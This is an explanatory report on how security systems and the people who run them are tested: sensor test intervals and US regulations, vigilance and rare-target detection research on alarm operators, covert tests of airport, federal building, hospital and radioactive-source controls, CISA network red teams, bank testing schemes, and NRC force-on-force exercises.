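Even a small gap of this kind can outweigh the benefit of frequent testing. Suppose the weekly test cannot reveal one in ten of the camera's failures, such as a loss of focus at night, and these hidden failures occur once in 20 years on average. If nothing else reveals them during the camera's ten years of service, the camera will spend about 21 percent of that time with a hidden fault, compared with 0.6 percent if the test revealed every failure. Testing every day instead of every week would barely change the 21 percent figure, so the site would do better to add a monthly test at night.

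### What US rules and guidance require

The required test frequency in the United States depends on the type of site. The federal rule for non-power reactors, as published by FindLaw, requires operators to test each intrusion alarm at the start and end of every period of use, and at least once every seven days. The rule for spent-fuel stores, also published by FindLaw, requires tamper indication and line supervision for all detection systems, and timely compensatory measures when equipment fails.

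The NRC guide describes two acceptable programs for testing perimeter alarms. In one, a guard crosses every segment once a week after notifying the alarm station, and every crossing must set off an alarm. The guards vary the order and spread the tests over the week. Every six months, and after any repair, testers run the 30 trials. The design goal is again a 0.90 probability of detection at 95 percent confidence.

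The other program replaces the easy weekly crossing with one in which the tester uses the approach most likely to get past that segment's sensor. If at least 50 of the year's 52 attempts set off an alarm, the site can skip the separate performance test. If three or more fail to do so, the site must start the count again. This option costs less and samples a whole year of weather. But 50 out of 52 gives only about 90 percent confidence, and adding up a year's results assumes that the sensor did not change. If it deteriorated in November, ten months of earlier successes could hide the decline.

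The US Department of Energy, which oversees nuclear weapons plants, puts more emphasis on judgment. Its *Physical Security Systems Assessment Guide* (2016) tells assessors to determine whether equipment works, is sensitive enough and meets its objectives in varied operating conditions. Assessors may test indoor sensors under vibration, on standby power, and with changes in voltage, temperature and humidity. Ideally, a test pushes the system to the limits of the threat defined for the site. The department acknowledges that safety, time and cost often prevent this, and that staff tend to be more alert when they know an assessment is under way.

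DOE assessors use maintenance records to help choose what to test, and where several doors have identical alarms, they may test only a sample. Sampling can reasonably establish whether a type of alarm suits its purpose, but it is likely to miss a single dead alarm. If one of 100 doors has a dead alarm, a random sample of ten doors will miss it 90 percent of the time. The site's own routine tests therefore have to cover every door.

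The requirements are looser for radioactive sources, such as those in hospitals and industry. The NRC's *Maintenance and testing* rule lets licensees follow the manufacturer's suggested test frequency, and requires a test at least once a year if the manufacturer suggests none. With yearly tests, a sensor that fails once in ten years would be broken without anyone knowing about 5 percent of the time, compared with 0.1 percent with weekly tests.

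These rules may change. The NRC's April 2026 proposal, *Modernizing Requirements Relating to Physical Protection of Category 1 and Category 2*, would revise the security rules for the larger radioactive sources. Its June proposal would give reactor operators more flexibility in how they implement security measures. If performance criteria replace fixed test intervals, operators will need good records of failures and repair times to show that their chosen intervals are short enough.

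## Experiments on the people who watch screens and answer alarms

A path calculation depends on how often an operator judges an alarm correctly, which tests of sensors and cameras do not measure. Since the 1940s, psychologists have measured how well people watch screens, mostly in two kinds of experiment. In vigilance experiments, people watch a display for an hour or two and report occasional signals, much as a guard watches monitors when no alarm is sounding. In visual search experiments, people look at one picture after another and decide whether each one contains a target, which is closer to judging camera images after an alarm.

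### How attention declines during a watch

During the Second World War, British airmen watching radar screens for German submarines missed more and more of them as their flights went on, although they were well trained and motivated. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate. According to the US National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection*, he built a simulated radar display called the clock test. A pointer moved around a dial in steps, and observers had to report when it occasionally made a double step. Their accuracy fell by about 10 percent in the first half hour and more slowly over the rest of a two-hour session.

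Many later experiments found the same decline. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of this research, compares results from three early laboratories that showed people about 30 signals an hour. People noticed roughly 67 to 85 percent of the signals at the start and 50 to 75 percent by the end. People also slow down. In a simulated radar task run for the US aviation regulator, the FAA (1978), 52 people took longer to notice changes as a two-hour session went on.

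Mackworth found that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline, but that urging people to pay attention had no effect. In a 1958 experiment, 30-second interruptions every five minutes also helped markedly. US airport screeners work at the X-ray machine for at most 30 minutes at a time. Researchers at Sandia National Laboratories could not find where that limit came from and proposed experiments to test it. The limit is plausible, since the National Academies reported that the decline ends after 20 to 35 minutes in many tasks.

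But an X-ray picture stays on the screen, unlike a double step on a dial, which is over in a moment. The British psychologist Donald Broadbent concluded in 1971 that detection does not decline in this way when signals remain visible. An alarm station can use this finding by keeping the alarm picture on the screen until the operator has judged it.

Experiments on watching several sources at once have had mixed results. The National Academies describe one experiment in which people monitoring three displays performed worse and worse from the first signal onward. In others, the performance of people monitoring 6 to 36 sources declined little or not at all over several hours, although they missed signals throughout.

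A Carnegie Mellon University experiment came closer to a guard's work. FMLink's *Carnegie Mellon* (2013) reports that 108 people trained for half an hour and then watched four camera views at a time for two hours. They spent most of that time counting and classifying hats, but also had to click when they saw a threat. The 36 people who were each shown two threats missed about 45 percent of them, and a group shown 25 threats missed about 25 percent. Most of the missed threats were blatant, such as someone brandishing a knife. The 45 percent figure is based on only 72 chances to notice a threat. Counting hats also made the task harder than simply watching, though guards often have other duties too.

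### Why people miss rare targets

The Carnegie Mellon result fits an earlier finding from searches of simulated baggage. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers missed 7 percent of targets when half of the bags contained one, 16 percent when one in ten did, and 30 percent when one in a hundred did. In the one-in-a-hundred condition, 12 people each searched 2,000 bags, so each had only 20 targets to find. They almost never reported a target that was not there.

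Data from the game Airport Scanner extend the pattern to even rarer items. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92 percent of the items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time. Some of the gap may exist because some items are easier to recognize than others.

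Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of yes-or-no decisions, separates two reasons for a miss. To the operator, each camera picture resembles an intruder to some degree. Intruders usually give a stronger impression than animals such as foxes, but the two ranges overlap. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the average impression from intruders and the average from foxes, measured in standard deviations. The criterion is the strength of impression at which the operator says yes. Fog leads to misses by lowering sensitivity. An operator who expects only foxes raises the criterion, and so misses more intruders and makes fewer false reports even though sensitivity is unchanged.

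When targets are rare, people seem to miss them mainly because their criterion shifts, so that they need stronger evidence before reporting one. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), who collected 62 comparisons from 29 publications in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, describe this as a consistent finding of earlier research. People also give up sooner. Wolfe and Van Wert (2010), in *Varying target prevalence reveals two, dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, found that observers were quicker to answer that no target was present, and *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* (2019) describes evidence that they look at fewer objects. The explanation may differ for moving pictures. *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* (2024) rejects early quitting as the cause there.

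Researchers still disagree about why detection declines during a long watch. A 1995 meta-analysis of 42 studies found a loss of sensitivity in most of them. Critics replied that people in these tasks make so few false reports that a stricter criterion can lower only the number of correct reports, which looks like lost sensitivity. *The vigilance decrement* also describes how a 2022 reanalysis of a large study replaced evidence for lost sensitivity with evidence for lapses, when people stop paying attention for a while. The remedy depends on the cause. Better lighting improves sensitivity and breaks may prevent lapses, but neither helps much if an operator has learned to expect a harmless cause, such as a fox, for every alarm.

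In several experiments that Caruso and colleagues review, people became more reluctant to report rare targets only when they got feedback on whether their answers were right. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* (2025) adds that the effect can appear without feedback if people already know that targets are rare. Alarm operators usually have both kinds of information, because they find out that nearly every alarm is harmless and they already know that intruders are rare.

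### Two hundred nuisance alarms for each real one

Suppose a station receives 200 nuisance alarms for each real one, and an operator judges 95 percent of each kind correctly. Among 201 alarms, the operator will on average report ten harmless ones as intruders and has a 95 percent chance of reporting the real one. A report of an intruder is therefore correct only about 9 percent of the time (0.95 ÷ 10.95). Guards who repeatedly go out and find only animals will want fewer reports, and the operator can reduce them by raising the criterion.

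The table shows the cost, using the standard bell-curve version of signal detection theory. Sensitivity stays the same in every row (d′ = 3.29):

| How readily the operator reports an intruder | Real intruders reported | False reports per 200 nuisance alarms | Chance that a report is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal error rates for both kinds of alarm | 95% | 10 | 9% |
| Half of all reports are correct | 73% | 0.7 | 50% |
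| Reports are as frequent as real intrusions | 65% | 0.4 | 65% |
| Never | 0% | 0 | No reports |

The third row represents probability matching, in which people adjust how often they say yes until it equals how often signals occur. *The vigilance decrement* cites an analysis of 30 published studies that strongly supported this as a cause of falling detection rates. The operator in the last row, who dismisses every alarm, is right 99.5 percent of the time, while the operator in the first row is right only 95 percent of the time. A site that scores operators on overall accuracy would therefore rate the operator in the last row higher, even though that operator never catches anyone.

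Sandia National Laboratories warns in its training notes that nuisance alarms can reduce detection through the "cry wolf" syndrome, though the notes give no experimental figures. An operator who distrusts a fence sensor might finish another task before checking the camera, or acknowledge the alarm without checking the camera at all. If the guards have one minute to spare, a delay of just over a minute is enough to let the intruder finish.

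Sites can check their logs for signs that operators distrust alarms by comparing how quickly operators assess alarms from noisy and quiet zones. Speed is a useful indicator because, in the 1958 experiment, people noticed the most signals and made the fewest false reports when they responded quickly.

A ratio of 200 to 1 is also far more favorable than most sites could expect. A site with 30 zones that just meets the NRC's goal of one nuisance alarm per zone per day has about 11,000 a year. If it can expect one intrusion in a thousand years, it will have about 11 million nuisance alarms for each real one. To reach 200 to 1, it would have to stage an intrusion about once a week without telling the operator. The weekly crossings in the NRC guide wouldn't count, because the guard notifies the alarm station first.

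### Threat image projection

Airports make threats less rare for screeners through threat image projection, which inserts pre-recorded X-ray images of guns, knives or bombs into pictures of passengers' bags. A screener who reports one learns immediately that it was artificial. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) explain in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* that many countries require the system and that it also serves to identify screeners who find too few threats.

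The great advantage of testing screeners with artificial threat images is that the right answer is known and the screener is doing normal work. But monthly scores can be noisy. If a screener who finds 80 percent of threats sees 20 artificial ones in a month, chance alone will produce a score of 70 percent or lower about one month in five. Evaluators also need to count false reports, since a screener who called every bag dangerous would find every threat. Artificial images sometimes have visible flaws or show unrealistic situations, and a screener who recognizes fakes by their flaws will score better than he or she would against real weapons. Even good images are of little use if the results are poorly recorded. In 2016 the Government Accountability Office, which audits US federal agencies, recommended that the airport security agency collect complete data on its assessments of X-ray operators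 and analyze them nationally (GAO (2016)).

The evidence that inserted targets also improve performance is encouraging but narrow. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, asked 102 students to search for a letter T among Ls. One picture in ten contained a T. In some blocks, the researchers added 50 pictures with feedback, of which either all or half contained a T, depending on the student's group. With the added pictures, students found more of the ordinary Ts, and false reports stayed below about 2 percent. When students had to search for both T and O, however, they improved more on the letter that appeared more often among the added pictures. A screener who sees many inserted images of guns may therefore become better at finding guns without improving much at finding a disguised bomb.

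Other results are less favorable. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* (2017) describes an attempt to reduce misses in seven ways. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and they also increased false reports. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016) found that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people examine each image. Becker and colleagues also describe mixed results for adding a second searcher, so neither method reliably reduces misses.

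An alarm station could use the same idea by inserting recorded intrusions into the operator's queue and telling the operator they were tests before guards leave. In one version of the student experiment, the added pictures raised the share of pictures with targets from 10 to 25 percent. A station with 30 nuisance alarms a day would need ten artificial intrusions a day to reach 25 percent. With one a week, it would need 29 weeks without a miss to show 90 percent correct assessment at 95 percent confidence, and more than four years to show it for each of eight operators sharing the shifts. Frequent insertions measure performance more precisely, but they also make intrusions much more common than in real life.

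### From volunteers to trained guards

Professionals show these failures too, not just bored students. In *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013) tested 125 newly trained US screeners, who found targets more reliably when half of the bags contained one than when 5 percent or fewer did. In a hospital study described in *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, researchers inserted 50 cancer cases into normal screening work over nine months, and the radiologists missed 30 percent of them. Motivation does not fully solve the problem either, as the wartime radar crews showed.

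The size of the effect is much harder to transfer. An alarm directs the operator to a particular place and may also be a useful interruption, which should make the task easier than searching a crowded bag or watching silent monitors. But intruders are far rarer than the targets in any of these experiments, and some may try to look harmless. Paavola and Moore (2025) also point out in *The effect of prevalence in a continuous monitoring task with dynamic scenes* that most rare-target experiments use still pictures.

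An analyst should therefore not copy Wolfe's 30 percent miss rate into a path calculation, but should be even more suspicious of a success rate near 100 percent that comes from announced tests. An operator's fatigue or distrust of alarms can also weaken every layer at once, because one person may judge the alarms from all of them.

### Software that filters the alarms

Automated video analysis can discard harmless alarms before the operator sees them, so that a larger share of the remaining alarms are real. Suppose that software removes 95 percent of nuisance alarms and wrongly discards 2 percent of real ones. The ratio of nuisance to real alarms drops from 200 to 1 to about 10 to 1. If operators then missed 16 percent of intruders instead of 30 percent, as volunteers in the 2005 experiment did when targets were roughly as rare, the site would recognize 82 percent of intruders (0.98 × 0.84)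 instead of 70 percent. But if the software discarded a fifth of the real alarms, the site would recognize only 67 percent, which is worse than without the software, even though operators would see far fewer alarms.

Testers can easily count the fall in nuisance alarms, but that count doesn't measure how many real alarms the software discards. To measure that, they need to stage intrusions. They also need to include the operator in the trial, because the nuisance alarms that get through the filter are likely to be the ones that look most like people, which may make each remaining decision harder. Caruso and colleagues also list computer-aided detection and AI cues among the factors that can change how people respond to rare targets. A fair trial would give the same operators comparable sets of recorded alarms with and without the software, mix in a few staged intrusions, and compare how many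 intruders they recognized and how long they took.

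## Covert tests by investigators and red teams

Announced tests overstate how well staff respond to alarms, because the staff know an intruder is coming. Covert tests measure how guards, screeners and network defenders perform during their normal work, and in several of these tests staff missed half or more of the attempts.

### Setting up a covert test

Testers first need authorization from someone entitled to give it, since they might otherwise be committing the offense they simulate. Investigators at the Government Accountability Office (GAO) often act at the request of congressional committees. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect US government and private networks, has tested critical infrastructure operators at the operators' request.

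A few people have to know about the test so that they can stop it if something goes wrong and tell the police it is not a real attack. If the shift supervisor knows, the test no longer measures how the supervisor responds, but if only an executive at headquarters knows, nobody on site can step in quickly.

Covert testers should attempt something a real attacker would try. In the tests of federal buildings described in GAO's *Federal Protective Service* (2025), investigators carried one prohibited item at a time in a backpack that also held ordinary items such as clothing, an umbrella and a notepad. Each prohibited item met the government's published definition, so nobody could argue that the guards had been right to let it through.

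Testers also need to decide in advance what counts as a pass. If a guard finds a knife but tells nobody, the guard has passed a test of finding weapons but failed a test of the whole procedure. The Federal Protective Service, which oversees the guards at these buildings, runs its own covert tests. GAO found that the service's staff had recorded similar outcomes as a pass in some cases and a fail in others.

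The safety controls for a covert test depend on what could go wrong. In the purchases of radioactive material described in GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2022), investigators inspected each package on arrival and refused delivery, so the material never left the control of the shipper or seller. They also had to abandon one purchase after a foreign seller asked a state regulator about the buyer's license. The regulator recognized the license as a forgery and called the FBI, which contacted GAO.

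### Airport checkpoints

The best-known covert test result was leaked. In June 2015, news reports said that undercover testers had got prohibited items past US airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. John Roth, the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), did not give a figure in public. In testimony that month, Roth (2015) confirmed that his office had tried to take simulated explosives and weapons through checkpoints and had found weaknesses caused by people and by technology. He offered to discuss the classified results with senators in a closed session.

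In September, after his office had finished a report on tests at eight airports, Roth called the results "disappointing and troubling" and said they were consistent across every airport, according to Techdirt's *TSA*. Emptywheel's *TSA Security Still Not Secure* quotes his explanation that the tests covered the checkpoint as a whole rather than separate parts of it. They found failures in technology, procedures and human judgment, and "layers of security simply missing". Separate tests of the scanner and the screener might not have revealed a missing layer.

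The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs the checkpoints, had complained about the earlier tests. Roth answered that his testers had no special knowledge or training. His reply addresses the possible objection that expert testers will beat any checkpoint, so their success reveals little about ordinary attackers. He also told senators that it would be "misleading to minimize the rigor of our testing", according to 50SkyShades. Defense Daily's *TSA’s Own Covert Testing Showed Failures, DHS IG Says* reports that TSA's own covert tests had produced similar results, so it is hard to blame the findings on a hostile auditor.

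The June disclosure led to the removal of TSA's acting head, according to The Washington Times (2015). His successor, Peter Neffenger, announced a plan to fix the weaknesses, and Roth praised the department's response as "swift and definite". But Roth pointed out that three earlier investigations in five years had found similar weaknesses, The District Sentinel reports. International Airport Review's *‘Disturbing’ TSA failures laid bare in undercover test* reports that after a later round of tests, a member of Congress called the classified briefing disturbing, and TSA had eight more recommendations to carry out. The secrecy that keeps attackers from learning where checkpoints are weak also keeps the public from knowing whether screeners have improved since 2015.

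### Guards at federal buildings and hospitals

GAO has published its results for federal buildings, with sensitive details removed. In 2024 its investigators made 27 attempts to carry a baton, pepper spray or a multi-tool with a knife into 14 buildings, 11 of which the government rated as high-risk. Contract guards found the item in 14 of the 27 attempts. They did about as well in the Federal Protective Service's own tests, missing roughly half of the items in 488 usable tests between 2020 and 2023.

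Guards also found more than 750,000 prohibited items during those four years. That count can't give a detection rate because it leaves out the items guards missed. If they caught half of the prohibited items that visitors brought, more than 750,000 others got in. Measuring the detection rate requires a test with a known number of attempts.

The Federal Protective Service learned little from its failures. Its staff listed "human factor" as the cause in more than 80 percent of the records, even where their own descriptions suggested faulty equipment or a poor second search. Retraining was also haphazard. Some guards who missed a simulated bomb took a course on explosives, while others took one on searching sensitive areas of the body.

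DHS agreed with all four of GAO's recommendations, three of which concerned better use of covert tests. FEDagent's *New Scrutiny on Protecting Federal Buildings* reports that the guard agency's director, Kris Cline, told Congress that fixing the problem was a big priority. Government Executive (2025) reported that the House voted 402 to 0 in 2025 for a bill that would require a standard process for analyzing covert tests and corrective training for guards who fail them. GAO still listed all four recommendations as open after an update from the department in May 2026.

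A test at Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) hospitals had an even worse result. GAO (2026) told senators that investigators had carried a multi-tool with an illegally long blade into all 30 facilities they tested in 2025. But 28 of the facilities had no metal detectors, which VA policy does not require, so staff had little chance of noticing a blade in a backpack. At those sites, the result reflects a decision not to screen visitors more than carelessness by guards.

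The other two hospitals had metal detectors, but one was not in use. The other detector sounded, but nobody questioned or searched the investigator. Sensing worked but assessment failed, so that hospital did not detect the weapon.

Another VA test measured attention more directly. In each of 26 attempts, an investigator sat in a waiting room for five minutes and drank from a bottle labeled vodka, which VA rules generally prohibit. Staff confronted the investigator once. Police or guards were nearby in eight of the other attempts, and in nine the investigators saw no security staff. Retraining might help when guards are nearby but don't respond, but not when no guards are there.

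Some hospital managers told GAO that they did without metal detectors because detectors would slow visitors down, take staff to run and make a hospital less welcoming. These concerns are reasonable. A covert test can show managers how much risk they accept by not screening visitors, but it cannot settle whether they should.

### Buying radioactive material

GAO has also tested whether a criminal could buy radioactive material suitable for a dirty bomb, which uses ordinary explosives to spread radioactivity. These tests examine paperwork and verification rather than guards. International guidance sorts radioactive sources into five categories, with category 1 the most dangerous. A category 3 source can permanently injure someone who handles it.

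In 2007, GAO used a fictitious company to get sellers to agree to supply a dangerous quantity of radioactive material. PBS (2007) reported an NRC commissioner's response that the agency had begun to require face-to-face meetings for all license requests. For a test published in 2016, GAO set up three fictitious companies. The NRC's controls worked in two cases, but the third company got a license and commitments to buy a category 2 quantity.

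In the most recent test, two US sellers accepted forged licenses and shipped category 3 sources, which arrived in November 2021 and March 2022. The NRC requires sellers of category 1 and 2 quantities to verify a license with the regulator or through its verification system, but lets sellers of category 3 quantities use easier methods. The test therefore showed a weakness in the rule, which retraining the sellers' staff would not fix. The foreign seller who discovered the forgery did so by checking with a regulator, which the law did not require.

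The NRC agreed that sellers should have to verify these licenses but refused to require this immediately. Its officials argued that a dirty bomb made with category 3 material would not do enough harm to justify an emergency order. GAO replied that such a bomb could cause hundreds of deaths during evacuations and billions of dollars in damage. It cited a 2019 accident at the University of Washington that involved less than a category 3 quantity and cost $156 million. The NRC, however, counts only prompt deaths and immediate health effects from radiation. Because the agencies disagree mainly about which harms should count, another successful purchase would not resolve their dispute.

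In March 2024 the NRC's commissioners announced that they could not reach a decision on the draft rule, and by March 2026 they had taken no further action, according to GAO. The NRC has also postponed work on licenses that are harder to forge and now expects to finish it in early 2027.

### Computer networks

CISA's red teams imitate skilled attackers on an organization's real network and measure dwell time, which is how long an intruder can stay there before anyone notices. Like the critical detection point in a path calculation, dwell time matters because an alert that arrives after the attacker has copied the data cannot prevent the theft.

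In August 2026 CISA published *A Tale of Two SOCs*, which compares its red team's simultaneous attacks on a water utility and an organization in the government services sector. A SOC, or security operations center, is the network equivalent of a central alarm station. The team used nearly identical methods on both organizations, according to WaterISAC's *CISA’s Red Team Advisory Puts a Water Utility Under the Microscope* (2026), so differences between the attacks cannot easily explain the different results.

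At the government services organization, the team took over several workstations and spread to other systems without the security center flagging it, according to Bennet's *CISA Rolls Out Red Team Advisory to Sharpen Cyber Defense Practices* (2026). Paganini's *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs* (2026) reports that the organization learned of the break-in only when CISA told it afterwards. Yet the center had received alerts and largely let the attack continue, according to eWeek's *CISA Red Team Tests Expose Cloud and Identity Gaps in Critical Infrastructure* (2026). As with the hospital's metal detector, the failure was in assessment rather than sensing.

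The water utility's defenders isolated the first affected computers within minutes. The testers then switched to an assumed-breach test, which assumes an attacker is already inside, and the defenders caught some of the later activity too. The testers eventually gained full control of both networks. The utility's outer defenses had stopped the first attempt, so the takeover reveals little about them. It shows that the defenders were much better at catching the first intrusion than at containing an intruder already inside.

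Bennet reports that CISA emphasized processes, communication and organizational structure as much as tools. CISA advised defenders to establish what normal activity looks like, refine their alert filters and remove internal barriers that slow a response. These are plausible explanations, but two organizations differ in many ways, and one pair of tests is not enough to tell which difference mattered most.

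In 2023 a CISA team spent eight months simulating a long-term attack by a foreign state on a federal agency, according to Security Boulevard's *Response to CISA Advisory (AA24-193A)* (2024). The agency's defenders had no notice. The problems CISA (2024) identified included poor handling of activity logs, bureaucracy that hindered the defenders, and too much reliance on recognizing known attacks. In another test, an infrastructure organization relied heavily on monitoring software on individual computers and had too little network-level protection, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Red Team Exercise Offers Ways to Tighten Infrastructure Cybersecurity*.

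After the covert phase, CISA's testers work directly with the defenders on the weaknesses they found. The two groups can compare each step of the attack with the alerts and find out whether a sensor missed it, a filter discarded it or an analyst dismissed it. The Federal Protective Service could not make that kind of diagnosis from its "human factor" records.

### Regular tests of banks

Financial regulators have made such tests routine. In the United Kingdom, the Bank of England and two other regulators have used a scheme called CBEST since 2014. American Banker's *UK cyber tests show banks' struggle with cybersecurity basics* explains that testers base their attacks on intelligence about real threats and carry them out on a firm's live systems. Regulators require the tests for firms important to the whole financial system, so the results do not come only from volunteers.

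The Bank of England analyzes prevention separately from detection and response. This is useful because a bank with strong outer defenses may never have to show whether it can detect an intruder inside. Regulators published their latest summary of results in January 2026, and American Banker reports that firms often failed to keep their systems securely configured. This weakness in prevention makes firms rely more on the people and software watching for intruders.

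The European Central Bank and the EU's national central banks created a similar framework, TIBER-EU, in 2018. A small control team at the bank knows about the test, but the defenders do not. Afterwards, the testers and defenders review the attack together. EU law now requires designated financial firms to undergo such tests at least every three years. Tests this infrequent can uncover serious weaknesses without showing how well a bank's defenders perform day to day.

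### How much a failure rate can show

The published rates look precise, but most come from small samples. The table gives the range of true detection rates that would be consistent with each result at 95 percent confidence if the attempts were independent and chosen at random:

| Test | Attempts detected | Range for the true detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Airport checkpoints (leaked figure) | 3 of 70 | 1–12% |
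| Federal buildings, GAO | 14 of 27 | 32–71% |
| Federal buildings, in-house tests | About half of 488 | About 45–55% |
| VA hospitals, knife | 0 of 30 | 0–12% |
| VA hospitals, vodka bottle | 1 of 26 | 0.1–20% |

None of these ranges should reassure a manager who needs a 90 percent detection rate. The hospital knife test result is nearly the opposite of the sensor test result, in which 30 detections in a row show a detection rate of at least 90 percent.

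The results are more uncertain than the table suggests. GAO chose buildings that varied in size and location, and warned that its samples do not represent all federal buildings or VA facilities. It also tested some buildings more than once, and guards who have just caught one tester may check the next visitor more carefully. Organizations that ask CISA for a test may care more about security than others do, or may already suspect a problem.

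The in-house tests have the narrowest range but the least reliable records, so the agreement between GAO's small, carefully documented sample and the larger one is better evidence than either result alone.

Agencies sometimes object that auditors dwell on a few failures. That is a fair point when auditors pick failures from a large body of routine work, but it is much weaker against a covert test that counts every attempt, including successful detections. DHS raised this objection to a 2024 audit of guard oversight, which was not a covert test. The deficient visits to guard posts were less than 1 percent of all visits, according to Government Executive's *Oversight of contract security guards at federal buildings is lacking, OIG says* (2024).

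Results should include abandoned attempts. GAO completed two of its three attempts to buy radioactive material with a forged license. In the third, which it abandoned, a seller's check exposed the forgery. Leaving out that attempt would suggest that sellers never notice forged licenses. Three attempts are far too few to estimate a failure rate, but they can show that a control is able to fail, which is often enough to justify fixing it.

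Testers' knowledge also affects what a rate means. If the design basis threat includes an insider, a tester who knows the procedures is a fair choice, and a failure is relevant even if the site would have caught a stranger. If the threat is an ordinary criminal, the same test may make the site look worse than it is. GAO's investigators used only publicly available information and technology to buy radioactive material, so their results are hard to dismiss as the work of insiders. Safety rules can make a site look better than it is, because testers have to give up some options that a real attacker would use.

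### Surprise and armed guards

Covert tests find failures of attention because they don't change what people expect. Operators who know that a test is coming have good reason to report an intruder more readily. In the earlier example with 200 nuisance alarms for each real one, an announced test could therefore show operators reporting 95 percent of intruders, and a covert test only 65 percent.

Advance notice also lets a supervisor fill an empty post, switch on an idle metal detector or remind the night shift whom to call. These steps are not necessarily dishonest, but they hide the conditions that an attacker would meet on an ordinary day. Even in an unannounced test, a guard who realizes what is happening can phone a warning to the rest of the building, so the first attempt of the day often gives the best evidence.

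Covert tests are dangerous at a site with armed guards, because a guard who believes the intrusion is real may shoot the tester, and other guards or the police may join the response. A real attack could also begin during the test, when the people who know about it expect alarms and may dismiss genuine ones. The organizers therefore need someone in the alarm station who can stop the response at once, and guards need a reliable way to confirm that the order to stop is genuine.

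A safer covert test at such a site covers only the first part of the response. Testers might trigger one alarm without warning, time the operator's assessment and the call to the response commander, and stop the test before armed guards set out. At one test a month, 29 successes in a row would take almost two and a half years. The test would not show whether the guards could reach an attacker in time and win. To test that part safely, a site has to tell its guards in advance that the attackers are not real.

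## Force-on-force exercises

Force-on-force exercises test whether a site's guards can defeat a mock adversary team. The NRC has led them at US reactors since 1991, according to Gardner (2026), a Reuters report. Since 2005, the law has required them at least once every three years. In 2026 the agency decided to hand them over to the plants.

### How the NRC stages an attack

Inspectors spend two separate weeks at a plant. In the first, they walk the site, study its written defense plan, and check how many guards it has and where they are positioned. They also run tabletop drills on a model of the plant to see how well the plan would work against various attacks and what the police would do. Active-duty members of US Special Operations Command then help them write scenarios aimed at possible weaknesses in the plan, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Report to Congress on the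 Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* for 2025.

Each scenario centers on a target set, the smallest combination of equipment or operator actions whose loss would probably cause serious damage to the reactor core or drain cooling water from the spent fuel. Destroying one pump may achieve nothing if a backup takes over, so the attackers have to disable everything in the set. At the two US fuel plants that handle weapons-usable uranium, the mock attackers may also try to steal material.

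The inspectors give the scenarios to the mock adversary team, which writes a detailed mission plan and rehearses it. Meanwhile, the plant prepares a schedule of events and instructions for the controllers, who act as referees. The plant can object to anything in a scenario that it considers unrealistic, too vague or beyond the design basis threat, according to *Additional Background on NRC's Force-on-Force Program*, published by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). If the two sides cannot agree, NRC managers decide whether the attackers may use the disputed tactic. At an NRC meeting with the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, participants discussed leaving such tactics out of the scenario until managers had ruled on them. The plant currently has two weeks between the inspectors' visits for this work, and will have three from 2027.

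During the exercise, the plant needs two guard forces. The normal shift continues to protect the plant while a second force fights the mock attackers. Both sides use weapons that fire blanks and laser equipment that registers hits. Controllers keep the exercise safe and rule on events that the players can only simulate, such as an explosion.

Afterwards the plant reviews its own performance, and the inspectors evaluate both the exercise and the review. If the exercise exposed a serious weakness, the plant may need compensatory measures until it has a permanent fix. Some of these weaknesses would be hard to find by reviewing documents. For example, NRC observers have noticed problems in how guards moved and identified targets, and their feedback helped plants reduce the risk of guards shooting each other.

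### Winning, losing and neither

The NRC has sorted results into four outcomes. The table combines its 2025 figures with those in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program* for 2024:

| Outcome | Meaning | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective | The guards carried out the approved plan and protected the target set | 34 | 30 |
| Marginal | The attackers disabled part of the target set but not all of it | 0 | 1 |
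| Ineffective | The attackers disabled the whole target set | 0 | 2 |
| Indeterminate | Something distorted the exercise so much that the NRC could not judge the result | 4 | 0 |
| Total | | 38 | 33 |

Guards can defeat the attackers and still get an indeterminate result if they used methods that the plan did not foresee or that conflicted with their training. The exercise is supposed to test the plan, and a win by improvisation does not show that the next shift would also win. Serious mistakes by controllers can make a result indeterminate too.

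The NRC carried out 18 inspections in 2025, with two exercises planned for each. It canceled three exercises, one because of a lapse in government funding and two because of bad weather. Canceling for weather is sensible when people are running with weapons, even simulated ones. But a real attacker could choose to attack during a storm, and the exercises provide little evidence of how guards would perform in those conditions.

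An ineffective exercise counts as a violation, but every such violation from 2018 to 2025 received the NRC's lowest rating, "very low" security significance. The rating means that the agency takes no further action once the plant has corrected the problem. The violations received this rating even though the mock attackers had disabled enough to damage the reactor core or the spent fuel.

### What 30 wins in 33 exercises show

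The guards succeeded in 91 percent of the 33 exercises in 2025. If the exercises were repeated trials of the same system, like crossings of a fence sensor, this result would imply, with 95 percent confidence, a true success rate of at least 78 percent. Counting the marginal result as a success raises that lower limit to 82 percent.

The loss rate also depends on how analysts count indeterminate exercises. In 2024 and 2025 together, the guards clearly lost 2 of 71 exercises, or 3 percent. Counting the four indeterminate exercises as losses would raise the rate to 8 percent.

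However, these exercises took place at different sites, with different guards, layouts and scenarios, so they were not repeated trials. Two exercises at the same site share a defense plan and probably many guards, so the second adds less information than an exercise at another site would. The inspectors also chose the scenarios to probe weaknesses, so the results don't come from a random sample of possible attacks.

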